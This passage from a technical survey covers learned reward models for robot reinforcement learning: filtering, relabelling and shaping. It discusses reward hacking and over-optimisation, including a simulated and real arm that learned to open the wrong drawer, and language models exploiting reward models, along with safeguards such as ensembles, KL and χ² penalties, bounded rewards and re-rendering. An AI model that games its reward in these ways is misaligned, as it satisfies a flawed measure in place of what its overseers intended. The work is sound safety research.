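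**Rank correlation across trajectories**, such as the Kendall's τ used for Robometer, compares the model's order with a known one. This is closer to what matters for a filter, but filtering depends only on which recordings score above the cut-off. Suppose a filter keeps 100 recordings out of 1,000. If the score puts the best 100 on top and orders the other 900 at random, τ is only 0.19, even though the filter keeps the right recordings. If the score instead puts the worst 100 on top and makes no other mistake, τ is 0.64, but the filter keeps the 100 worst recordings. The owner would learn more by comparing recordings just above the cut-off with some just below it, and by watching a few from the very top.

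**Correlation with the environment's reward at each step** is the Pearson correlation, from −1 to 1, between the learned reward and the environment's reward. It can be computed only where the environment's reward is available. It is a better test for relabelling and shaping than for filtering, because a filter adds up rewards over a recording, and errors at single steps can cancel in the total. If quality is constant within each recording and the errors are independent, a correlation of 0.1 per step becomes 0.71 for totals over 100 steps and 0.95 over 1,000.

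Shaping needs correct reward values in states the policy will reach only later in training, and these tests don't cover those states if they use only existing recordings. The tests also don't measure the reward's zero point, which matters in online training when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts.

### SARA's correlations and its policies

Rajaram and colleagues measured the per-step correlation on six full D4RL datasets. They argue that the simulator's reward is a fair substitute for the labellers' wishes because the labellers' instructions closely match it. In Hopper, for example, both value speed and stability. These are the results with the original labels, averaged over eight runs:

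| Dataset | Correlation, Preference Transformer | Correlation, SARA | Policy score, Preference Transformer | Policy score, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.04 | 0.39 | 74.5 | 84.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | −0.09 | 0.55 | 89.6 | 80.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.34 | 0.73 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.50 | 0.84 | 109.7 | 108.4 |
| Kitchen partial | 0.22 | 0.39 | 59.5 | 64.8 |
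| Kitchen mixed | 0.01 | 0.06 | 53.3 | 50.5 |

SARA has the higher correlation with the environment's reward on all six datasets but the better policy on only three. The largest mismatch is on Hopper medium-expert. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that a good Bradley–Terry reward can be better than the environment's reward for training on expert-heavy data. If so, correlation with the environment's reward is a poor measure of how useful a learned reward is. The Hopper mismatch may also be noise, since the two policies' scores differ by nine points and the standard error of that difference could be as large as 20.

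Including the flipped labels, there are 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. SARA's correlation was higher than the Preference Transformer's in all 24, and its policy was better in 16. This is weak evidence about whether correlation predicts policy quality, because SARA may produce better policies for some other reason. Comparing the Preference Transformer with and without denoising is more informative, since each version has the higher correlation in at least ten cases. The version with the higher correlation had the better policy in 13 of the 24, about as often as expected by chance. Many of the differences are small, so a weak relationship could still exist.

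Some results are hard to reconcile with a strong link between a reward model's correlation and its policy's score. On Hopper medium-expert, flipping a fifth of the labels lowered SARA's correlation from 0.55 to 0.14, but its policy score rose from 80.5 to 85.2. On Kitchen mixed, with 40% of the labels flipped, the denoised Preference Transformer had a correlation of −0.49, but its policy scored 46.4, compared with 54.0 for the policy trained on the true reward. On Kitchen partial, the policies trained on learned rewards outscored the one trained on the true reward, even when a fifth of the labels were wrong and the Preference Transformer's correlation was −0.10.

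A reward model's scores can also correlate highly with the true reward without being accurate for single steps. Half of the medium-expert data comes from an expert, whose steps usually earn more. A score that depended only on which policy made a recording would therefore correlate with the true reward. Such a score would be enough for filtering, but it wouldn't show which actions within a recording were better.

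### Good policies from uninformative rewards

If a reward that runs against the true one can still produce a decent policy, perhaps the policy doesn't depend much on the reward. Shin and colleagues tested zero and average rewards on 17 datasets, including Hopper medium-replay and the medium maze. They used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those it estimates are better than usual. The table shows some of the returns, averaged over three runs.

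| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

Shin and colleagues treated a dataset as a useful test of reward learning if removing the true reward lowered the return by about 20% or more, on a scale whose low end is the return from the worst alternative to it. Only five of the 17 datasets qualified: the two mazes, merging traffic, HalfCheetah random and Kitchen complete. Kitchen complete is a doubtful case because its returns were around 0.3 with either the true reward or a reward of zero. The clear cases have data from many different tasks or from random behaviour, so copying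 all of it gives a poor policy.

With zero reward, no action looks better than another, so AWR gives them all equal weight and becomes behaviour cloning. If it still performs well, cloning is about as good as AWR with the true reward. This can happen because the data are good or because the algorithm is weak. On HalfCheetah, AWR with the true reward earned 4,096 from medium data but only 468 from expert data, so its expert result is weak evidence about whether rewards matter.

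In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant reward at every step encourages staying upright. This probably explains why using the average reward as the constant did better than using zero on all five Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, and neither constant had a consistent advantage there.

### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained policies on deliberately wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negative of the true reward. Their roughly 16,000 training runs covered five offline algorithms. The table gives D4RL scores on Hopper for two of them, IQL and ATAC. ATAC is designed to be pessimistic about anything the data don't cover. For the wrong rewards, they also removed the steps in which the robot falls, so the table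 includes a control with the true reward and the same steps removed.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

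On the medium data, ATAC did better with the true reward negated than with the true reward. Cloning the same data scored only 53.3, so ATAC did more than copy it. Li and colleagues attribute this result to a "survival instinct", an incentive to stay within the recorded states over the long term.

Suppose every step upright earns −1, γ is 0.99, and falling ends the episode. An ordinary agent would fall as soon as possible, since staying up forever has a return of −100 and falling after ten steps has a return of about −9.6. If the falls are removed from the data, a pessimistic algorithm has no record of what follows a stumble and assigns it a very low value, say −200. Stumbling after ten steps then has an estimated return of about −190, so the agent stays upright for −100. The wrong reward hardly matters because the penalty for leaving the data is larger.

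Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the recorded states and actions. If the data ensure that every such policy is nearly optimal at the intended task, any reward will work. They call this property of the data positive data bias. Most Hopper and Walker2d datasets have a form of it, because bad recordings end early in a fall, so the longest recordings tend to be the best.

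The medium-replay data are more varied, with many ways of staying upright, so the reward has to distinguish between them. On these data, ATAC's score fell to between 48 and 77. In HalfCheetah, all recordings have the same length, and wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than cloning.

On medium-replay, removing the falls lowered IQL's score to 6.1 even with the true reward, so its collapse can't be blamed on the wrong rewards. These results therefore aren't proof that IQL needs a good reward. Li and colleagues also used the true score to tune each algorithm for each dataset and reward.

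They propose measuring the bias of a dataset before using it as a benchmark:

bias = J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If 100 is the best score, ATAC gives Hopper medium a bias of 11.8 and medium-replay one of 1.9. A value near 1 means that a wrong reward can ruin the policy. Rajaram and colleagues compared SARA with the true reward but not with wrong ones, so their scores don't show how much of the performance came from the labels.

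The survival instinct also gives the owner a reason to filter even if she then relabels, because the recordings she keeps limit what the policy can do, whatever its reward. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets and ran ATAC on the rest. The policy stayed within the safety limit on nine datasets. The best specialised method for each dataset, which was given all the data and the limit, did so on seven. These are averages of only three runs, but they suggest that simple filtering can achieve some of what the reward would otherwise have to. However, if nearly all the owner's recordings show the arm moving clockwise, the same effect may make a pessimistic algorithm keep it moving clockwise even with a correct reward.

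### Low error and high regret

Online training has no comparable mechanism for keeping the policy close to the data, so the accuracy of the reward matters more. The relevant measure of harm is regret, the difference between the best possible true return and the policy's true return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the size of the reward model's error doesn't determine regret. For a reward R and a tiny number ε, the rewards εR and −εR are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. R and 1,000R give the same ranking, even though they are numerically far apart.

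Fitting the reward closely on the recordings doesn't solve the problem, because optimisation changes which behaviour is common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, is about this gap between training error and regret. A small example is enough to show it. Suppose an arm chooses once between three movements, and the owner has 1,000 recorded choices:

| Movement | Recordings | True reward | Learned reward |
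|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 899 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 1 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will always choose the exploit and earn 0, the worst possible result, even though the reward does very well in tests. Its average error is 0.003, its correlation with the true reward is 0.95, and it predicts 99% of the comparisons that aren't ties. A filter that uses this reward to select the top 100 recordings keeps the exploit and 99 good movements, so a policy cloned from them earns 1.98.

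This failure requires some behaviour to be so rare in the data that a large error on it barely affects the average. If the exploit made up a tenth of the recordings and the average error were still 0.003, the error on the exploit could be at most 0.03, so the failure could not happen here.

Regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the data, reduces the damage but doesn't remove the need to know how wrong the reward is. With a penalty of b times the KL divergence, the best policy chooses each movement in proportion to

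share in the data × exp(learned reward / b).

| Penalty b | Share of exploits | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 7% | 1.47 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.01 |

Lowering the penalty from 0.4 to 0.2 turns an improvement into a loss. The owner couldn't have predicted this from her test results, because they come almost entirely from the other 999 recordings.

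*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes rare behaviour common:

χ² = Σ (new share)² / (share in the data) − 1.

Always choosing the good movement has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a χ² of 9. For the exploit, the figures are 6.9 and 999. The advantage of χ² is that it gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards in the data, with r above zero, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

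true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The reason is that the learned reward is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. A policy can gain at most √χ² standard deviations from the remainder, so any further gain in learned reward must come from the true reward. In the example, the formula gives a minimum gain in true reward of 2.1 standard deviations for always choosing the good movement, and the actual gain is 3.0. For the exploit, it gives a maximum loss of 3.7, and the actual loss is 3.6.

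*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a penalty that depends on the per-step correlation r, with strength proportional to √(1 − r²). This factor is 0.31 for a correlation of 0.95 and 0.84 for a correlation of 0.55. The guarantee doesn't apply at −0.09, the Preference Transformer's correlation on Hopper medium-expert. That policy still did well, which is possible because the guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't predict typical performance. The penalty is hard to set in practice because r depends on the true reward, so someone with only preferences has to guess r.

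For robots, these shares should describe how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. A penalty on action choices alone can miss a small change in those choices that leads to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* reports that penalties on visited states and actions improved the true reward in every environment tested, while penalties on action choices were hard to tune in some of them.

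### Comparing rewards by the policies they favour

In a simulator with a known true reward, researchers can use a better test than per-step correlation with that reward. For the arm on a circle, adding the shaping bonus from the ideal potential makes every step of the best route earn 0, including the one that touches the target, but leaves the best policy unchanged. A step-by-step comparison would make this shaped reward look wrong.

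Skalse and colleagues avoid this by first removing any difference between the rewards that can't change the order of policies, such as potential-based shaping. They then scale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains one version of the scale, on which 0 means the rewards put policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and about 0.5 means no relation. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of distance sets upper and lower limits on worst-case regret. An earlier measure, EPIC, also removes shaping but lacks these guarantees.

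The distance is well suited to judging a reward for online training, where the agent may try any policy. It is too strict for filtering, because it also counts the reward's errors on behaviour that appears in none of the recordings. It also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so someone with only recordings and labels can't compute it exactly.

### An experiment with all three uses

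None of the experiments described so far filters, relabels and shapes with the same learned reward, so differences between studies could come from the reward, the data or the algorithm. A direct comparison would start with a task on which uninformative rewards fail, such as the medium maze. The researchers would train about a dozen reward models on different numbers of labels and different rates of labelling error, and record all the usual test results before training any policy. They would then use each reward model in three ways:

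- **Filter:** clone the top tenth of the recordings, with clones of all the data and of a random tenth as controls.
- **Relabel:** run IQL on all the data, with zero rewards and shuffled learned rewards as controls. Shuffling keeps the scale and average of the rewards but destroys their information.
- **Shape:** start from the clone of all the data and train online with the task reward plus the learned reward at several weights, with the task reward alone as the control.

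At regular points in training, the experimenters would record the learned reward and ask people who had not supplied the original labels to compare each policy's behaviour with that of a policy cloned from all the data. The labellers shouldn't know which policy they are watching. About 200 comparisons are enough to distinguish a policy that people prefer 60% of the time from one they prefer half the time. The comparisons should cover several training runs so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

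If filtering is safer than shaping, people should still approve of the filtered policies even with the worse reward models, while shaped policies should keep gaining learned reward as human approval of them falls. If relabelling is as good at stitching as reputed, it should beat filtering on routes that no recording contains, and shuffling the rewards should remove that advantage. Shaping would be worth its risks if people preferred the shaped policies to both the filtered and the relabelled ones, at a shaping weight chosen without the true reward. With a dozen reward models, the researchers could also check which test result best predicted human approval for each use. I expect accuracy near the filter's cut-off to predict approval of filtered policies well, but I don't expect any test on the original recordings to predict approval of shaped policies reliably.

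## Which safeguards against over-optimisation have evidence behind them

Tests on offline trajectories can't reliably predict what a policy will do once it trains on a learned reward, so reward shaping also needs safeguards during training. Filtering needs fewer safeguards because the cut-off limits how common a bad type of trajectory can become in the filtered data. The table shows where each safeguard applies and where researchers have tested it.

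| Safeguard | Filtering | Shaping | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering the scene before scoring | If a simulator can rebuild the recordings | Yes | Simulated and real robot arm |
| Fresh labels on current behaviour | Yes, on the selected recordings | Yes | Games, simulated control, language models |
| Virtual preferences | No | Yes | Simulated control |
| Several reward models | Yes | Yes | Language models |
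| Staying close to the data | Built into the cut-off | Yes | Language models, simulated control |
| Bounding the reward | Rarely matters | Yes | Language models |
| Limiting or reducing the shaping weight | No | Yes | A few fixed weights in simulated control |
| Stopping when people see no improvement | For choosing the cut-off | Yes | Language models, mostly with AI judges |

### Removing credit for the wrong object

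In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm and a real one, each with and without a safeguard. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that it had succeeded. In the table, "wrong drawer" means that the arm opened the upper drawer instead.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
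|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's own success signal | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer with re-rendering | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. A developer who looked only at the success rate, or only at the 85% figure, would have thought that the reward was working.

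Opening the wrong drawer became more common during training even though it scored slightly lower than opening the right one. In the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Training replaced those low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong drawers. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's share by exp(score/b). If every attempt scored the average for its type, a penalty of b = 0.5 would raise successes to 30% and wrong drawers to 23%, close to the measured results.

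The safeguard changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object not named in the instruction back where it started and renders the scene again. Attempts on the wrong drawer then look as if they achieved nothing, and their average score falls to 0.19. As a control, Luo and colleagues rendered the scene again without moving anything back, and the extra failures returned. They also tried giving zero reward whenever another drawer moved, but this failed because other drawers often move slightly in successful attempts too.

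On the real arm, re-rendering reduced wrong-drawer failures by 13 points compared with plain Robometer (95% interval about 3 to 23). All these policies were trained in simulation. Luo and colleagues tested the policies trained with re-rendering after the others, so a change in the set-up could explain part of the difference. The method needs a simulator during training and corrects only one kind of error, so it would not help if an arm reached the right target by a route its owner dislikes.

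Robometer's published training recipe, which combines progress rewards with automatic stopping, failed in the same way. In the drawer task, its success detector fired on 89% of wrong-drawer attempts but only 73% of successful ones. Robometer's good results in earlier real-robot training may therefore not extend to scenes where a similar object sits next to the target.

Luo and colleagues also propose a check before training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt, and compares the average score of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they would replace. The check's prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training then raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

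The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. It works better than tests on old recordings because it uses the behaviour of the policy that will be trained. But it can detect only failures the policy already makes, and an arm may not spin or circle before training. For a filter, a similar labelled sample would show how many wrong-object recordings score above the cut-off.

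### Fresh labels on current behaviour

An exploit becomes easier to find as the agent uses it more often. If one recording in 1,000 contains the exploit, 100 random pairwise comparisons have an 18% chance of including it. If the agent uses the exploit half the time, about half of all random comparisons of its new behaviour pair the exploit with something else, and a few dozen labels can then lower the exploit's learned reward.

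The best evidence from games for continuing to label during training comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only after labelling had stopped. Someone filtering offline trajectories can get a similar benefit in one round by labelling the trajectories that the reward model ranks highest, refitting the model and ranking all the trajectories again.

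Results on language models are less encouraging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on newly discovered exploits did not prevent further exploitation in clinical counselling and creative writing. The paper's method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds explicit penalties for exploits as they appear. This gave better answers than the reward model alone and allowed longer training. However, a judge has to check every answer for the penalised behaviour, and the method can respond to an exploit only after it has appeared.

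Fresh labels also require people to be available during training. In some systems, people score the agent continuously as it acts, but Ji and Chen's *Pref-GUIDE* describes such scores as often noisy and inconsistent. Fresh labels cannot correct a fault that the labellers share, such as valuing hits over points in Pong.

### Virtual preferences

People who compare an agent's behaviour during training spend most of their time waiting for new clips. Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024), in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, replaced these comparisons with virtual preferences, which a program creates by labelling recorded behaviour as better than the agent's current behaviour. The reward model trains on both kinds of preference:

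loss = L_preference − average of log σ(r̂(x) − r̂(x′)).

L_preference is the Bradley–Terry loss on the real labels, σ is the logistic function, x is a state-action pair from the offline dataset, and x′ is one from the agent. The reward model keeps learning as the agent trains, so if the agent finds an exploit that is absent from the offline dataset, the virtual preferences lower the exploit's reward even if no one notices it.

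However, they lower the reward for genuine improvements too. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second network that estimates α, the probability that a virtual label is right. With Δ = r̂(x) − r̂(x′), the recorded behaviour is preferred with probability

α σ(Δ) + (1 − α) σ(−Δ).

When α is 0.5, this is 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the virtual label no longer affects the rewards. The second network uses Δ and the point in training at which the agent produced x′, because later behaviour is more likely to be better than the recordings.

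The main experiment used seven simulated control tasks with 50 recordings each, made by policies at a fifth of full performance. For each task, a program used the true reward to compare all 1,225 pairs of clips. In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and a score of 1 matches an agent trained for five million steps on the true reward. The other agents trained for one million steps, and each score is the average of five runs.

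| Task | Recordings | Frozen reward | Frozen reward, cloning penalty | Virtual preferences, α fixed at 1 | Virtual preferences, α learned | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
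| HumanoidStandup | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | −4.23 | −4.55 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

Virtual preferences with a learned α beat the frozen reward on six of the seven tasks. Without this method, the agent mostly matched the recordings. The improvement was largest on Pusher, where an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The recordings covered a narrow range of positions, while the untrained arm began far from the cylinder. In a related test with better recordings, the reward with virtual preferences ranked the agent's early attempts correctly, but the frozen reward did not. Part of the gain on some tasks may come from starting with a cloned policy, since the frozen-reward agent started without one.

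The advantage shrank with fewer labels. With 300 comparisons, virtual preferences beat the frozen reward on only four tasks. One possible reason is that the formula gives the same probability if α becomes 1 − α and Δ changes sign. Virtual labels therefore can't show which behaviour is better without real labels.

Zhang and colleagues also used real human labels on four Hopper and Walker2d datasets. The frozen reward averaged 0.25. Virtual preferences averaged 0.46, slightly below the recordings themselves at 0.50. CAIL, which imitates the recordings and uses the preferences to decide how much weight each one gets, averaged 0.71. When human labels are limited, using them to give good recordings more weight may therefore work better than using them to learn a reward for online training.

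### Several reward models instead of one

Disagreement between reward models, which Shin and colleagues used to choose comparisons, can also expose scores that are too high, because the models tend to differ where the labels don't determine the answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k models:

- the mean of their scores
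- the lowest score
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five models score an exploit at 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and all score a sound answer at 1.5. Averaging the scores favours the exploit, whose mean is 2, because one model heavily overrates it. Taking the lowest score favours the sound answer, because the exploit's lowest score is 0. The third method, which subtracts c times the variance from the mean, also favours the sound answer. With c = 0.5, it gives the exploit 2 − 0.5 × 4.4 = −0.2 and leaves the sound answer at 1.5.

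The experiments repeated the 2022 set-up with a gold model, but in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. With best-of-n sampling, neither using the lowest score nor penalising variance led to over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Performance was up to 30% higher than with a single model when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when a quarter were wrong. Using the plain mean did lead to over-optimisation when there were wrong labels.

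These results should also be relevant to filtering, which selects from a fixed supply too. Keeping the top 1% of recordings gives a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the full set. An owner could train five reward models, put their scores on the same scale, and rank each recording by its lowest score. But all these tests used language models, and none trained a robot on recordings chosen this way.

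With reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three outputs instead of three separate networks, and the policy's gold score was about the same.

Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake. Five models trained on the feeding robot's recordings might all give a high score to moving the spoon past the mouth. The low variance between their scores would then make the bad score look trustworthy. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

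Other methods use signals besides disagreement between reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where human annotators' judgements vary, as well as where the reward models in an ensemble disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are unusual for the original language model. This penalty can catch some errors that all the models in an ensemble share, because an answer can be unusual even if they all give it the same score.

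For offline training, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and Schölkopf, 2024) uses a learned model of the environment to simulate trajectories for people to compare. The method is optimistic when choosing comparisons that are informative about the best policy, and pessimistic about behaviour that the data don't cover.

### Staying close to the data

On language models, a KL penalty works, but using it alone can reduce performance. With a single reward model and a quarter of the labels wrong, Coste and colleagues needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and performance suffered. With an ensemble of reward models, using either the lowest score or a variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely affected performance.

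Cloning penalties, which penalise the policy for not copying recorded actions, have had mixed results in control tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding a cloning penalty to the frozen reward raised the score on Ant from −0.35 to 0.57 but made an already very poor result on Pusher slightly worse. With 300 labels, the penalty no longer helped on Ant either.

The form of this penalty may be part of the problem. To let the agent improve on weak recordings, the penalty applies only where the agent's value network gives the recorded action a higher value than the agent's own choice. Those values come from the learned reward, so if the reward model scores an exploit too highly, the exploit will have a higher value than the recorded action and the penalty will switch off when it is needed. The penalty also covers only recorded states, so it has no direct effect once the agent has moved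 far from them.

Even a small move away from the starting policy can make a bad outcome more common. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler optimisation only slowed the problem. Policies trained on Robometer's rewards ended about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards without the fault, so a developer couldn't have detected the fault from KL divergence alone. A KL penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed.

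A hard limit on distance avoids one weakness of a penalty, which is that a high enough score can always outweigh it. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use such a limit in their method, BRIDGE. It clones expert demonstrations and then considers only policies within a fixed Hellinger distance of the clone. In its usual form, the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

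H² = 1 − Σ √(pq).

If an exploit makes up 0.1% of the clone's behaviour, a limit of H = 0.3 allows it to rise to at most about 20%, and a limit of 0.15 to about 6%, however high its score. The developer can therefore calculate the worst case for online training in advance, as with a filter's cut-off.

Within this limit, BRIDGE repeatedly picks two policies for a person to compare. It chooses the pair that maximises

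c × ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖ + B(π₁) + B(π₂).

Here φ(π) is the average feature vector of a policy's trajectories. The distance between the two vectors gives more weight to differences that earlier answers provide little information about. B is a bonus for states and actions with few observations, and c sets the balance. The objective therefore favours uncertainty to speed up learning, while the distance limit keeps the policies close to the demonstrations.

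Macuglia and colleagues prove that total regret over T comparisons, with n demonstrations, is at most about

√T × [√log(1 + T/n) + 1/√(n p_min)],

leaving out constants and further logarithms. The term p_min is the probability of the rarest state and action that the expert visits. For 100 comparisons, going from ten demonstrations to 1,000 divides the first term in the brackets by five and the second by ten. With unlimited demonstrations, the regret goes to zero.

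The theorem assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy and that the reward is linear in known features, so it doesn't cover an owner who wants behaviour that is missing from her recordings. In two small discrete tasks and on Reacher and Ant, BRIDGE had lower total regret than either the clone or online preference learning, over 20 runs. A large limit narrowed the search less, and a very small one could exclude the best policy. The experiments show that the limit can make learning more efficient, but they didn't test it against an exploitable reward.

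### Bounding the learned reward

If a reward model can give one answer a score of 1,000, the policy may sacrifice everything else to produce that answer. A bounded reward limits what any single mistake can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use

bounded reward = σ(r̂ − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer from the original language model. The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer is better than the reference. If a good answer scores 3 above the reference and an exploit 10 above it, the gap between them shrinks from 7 to about 0.05. The exploit still ranks first, but a modest KL penalty or task reward can now outweigh its advantage.

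Jiayi Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter language model with several versions of the reward. An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on a standard test, adjusting for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped near the running mean | 0.0% |
| From five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% |
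| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference | 70.8% |

Clipping also bounds the reward, yet it failed completely, likely because the clipping range follows the running mean. Unlike a fixed reference, its upper limit rises as the policy finds higher scores. The KL penalty in these runs was also very small, which made the unprotected reward look especially bad. In a separate test, a larger KL penalty also improved the win rate.

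The sigmoid had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint. It mainly helped by keeping performance high for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. On one of four language models, training was stable even without it. The benefit was also smaller with an algorithm that has no value network, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making values easier to learn.

In these experiments, the model receives the bounded reward once, at the end of its answer. A robot usually receives its learned reward at every step, so even a bounded score can add up over a long episode, as it did for the circling arm. The sigmoid gives 0.5 to behaviour that only matches the reference, so the owner should subtract 0.5 if the agent can postpone the end of an episode. She could instead limit the total by giving one bounded score for the whole attempt at the end, but the agent would then have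 to learn which steps contributed to it.

Bounding the reward does little for a filter. Applying a sigmoid with a fixed reference to each trajectory's total score preserves their order, so the filter selects the same ones. Bounding can matter only if it is applied to each step's score before summing, because it then stops one extremely high score from dominating a trajectory's total.

### Limiting the weight and deciding when to stop

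A bounded score also lets the owner limit how much task return she can lose. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is λ, the learned term can add at most λ/(1 − γ) to any policy's return. The best policy under the combined reward therefore falls short of the best possible task return by at most λ/(1 − γ).

For the arm on a circle, where γ is 0.9 and the best task return is 0.81, any weight below 0.081 guarantees that the arm still reaches the target. The counter-clockwise route needs a weight above 0.038, so the owner can choose a weight between the two without first finding the point at which circling earns a higher total return than reaching the target. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy. It also requires much smaller weights for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that the arm gives up no more than 0.2 of the task return requires a weight of at most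 0.002.

Few experiments have examined the weight. Tests of the reason-guided model compared only two fixed weights. Liu and colleagues gradually raised the weight in ALIGN-GAP, so their results don't support reducing it over time.

Reducing the learned reward's weight during training makes sense when that reward is only meant to speed up learning. Once the arm can reach the target, training on the task reward can correct any bad behaviour the arm has learned. If the owner wants the learned reward to change the goal, reducing its weight eventually undoes that change.

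Stopping early requires a measure that falls when behaviour gets worse, but the learned reward often keeps rising. Jiayi Fu and colleagues found that their bounded reward levelled off while the policy's win rate was still high, so a developer could stop there. They relied mainly on AI judges, but two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

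For robots, the measure used to decide when to stop training is critical. On the drawer task, a rule based only on success would have let training continue. The people judging the robot need to see the whole attempt and compare it with the behaviour they asked for, including whether the robot disturbed objects that should have stayed in place.

Human judgements are also noisy. With 200 comparisons at each checkpoint, a fall from 60% to 55% in how often people prefer the policy to the original clone is about one standard error. Comparing each new checkpoint directly with the last one that people approved is more efficient, because it avoids combining the errors of two separate measurements. If people fail to prefer the new checkpoint twice in a row, the owner can stop training and return to the approved one.
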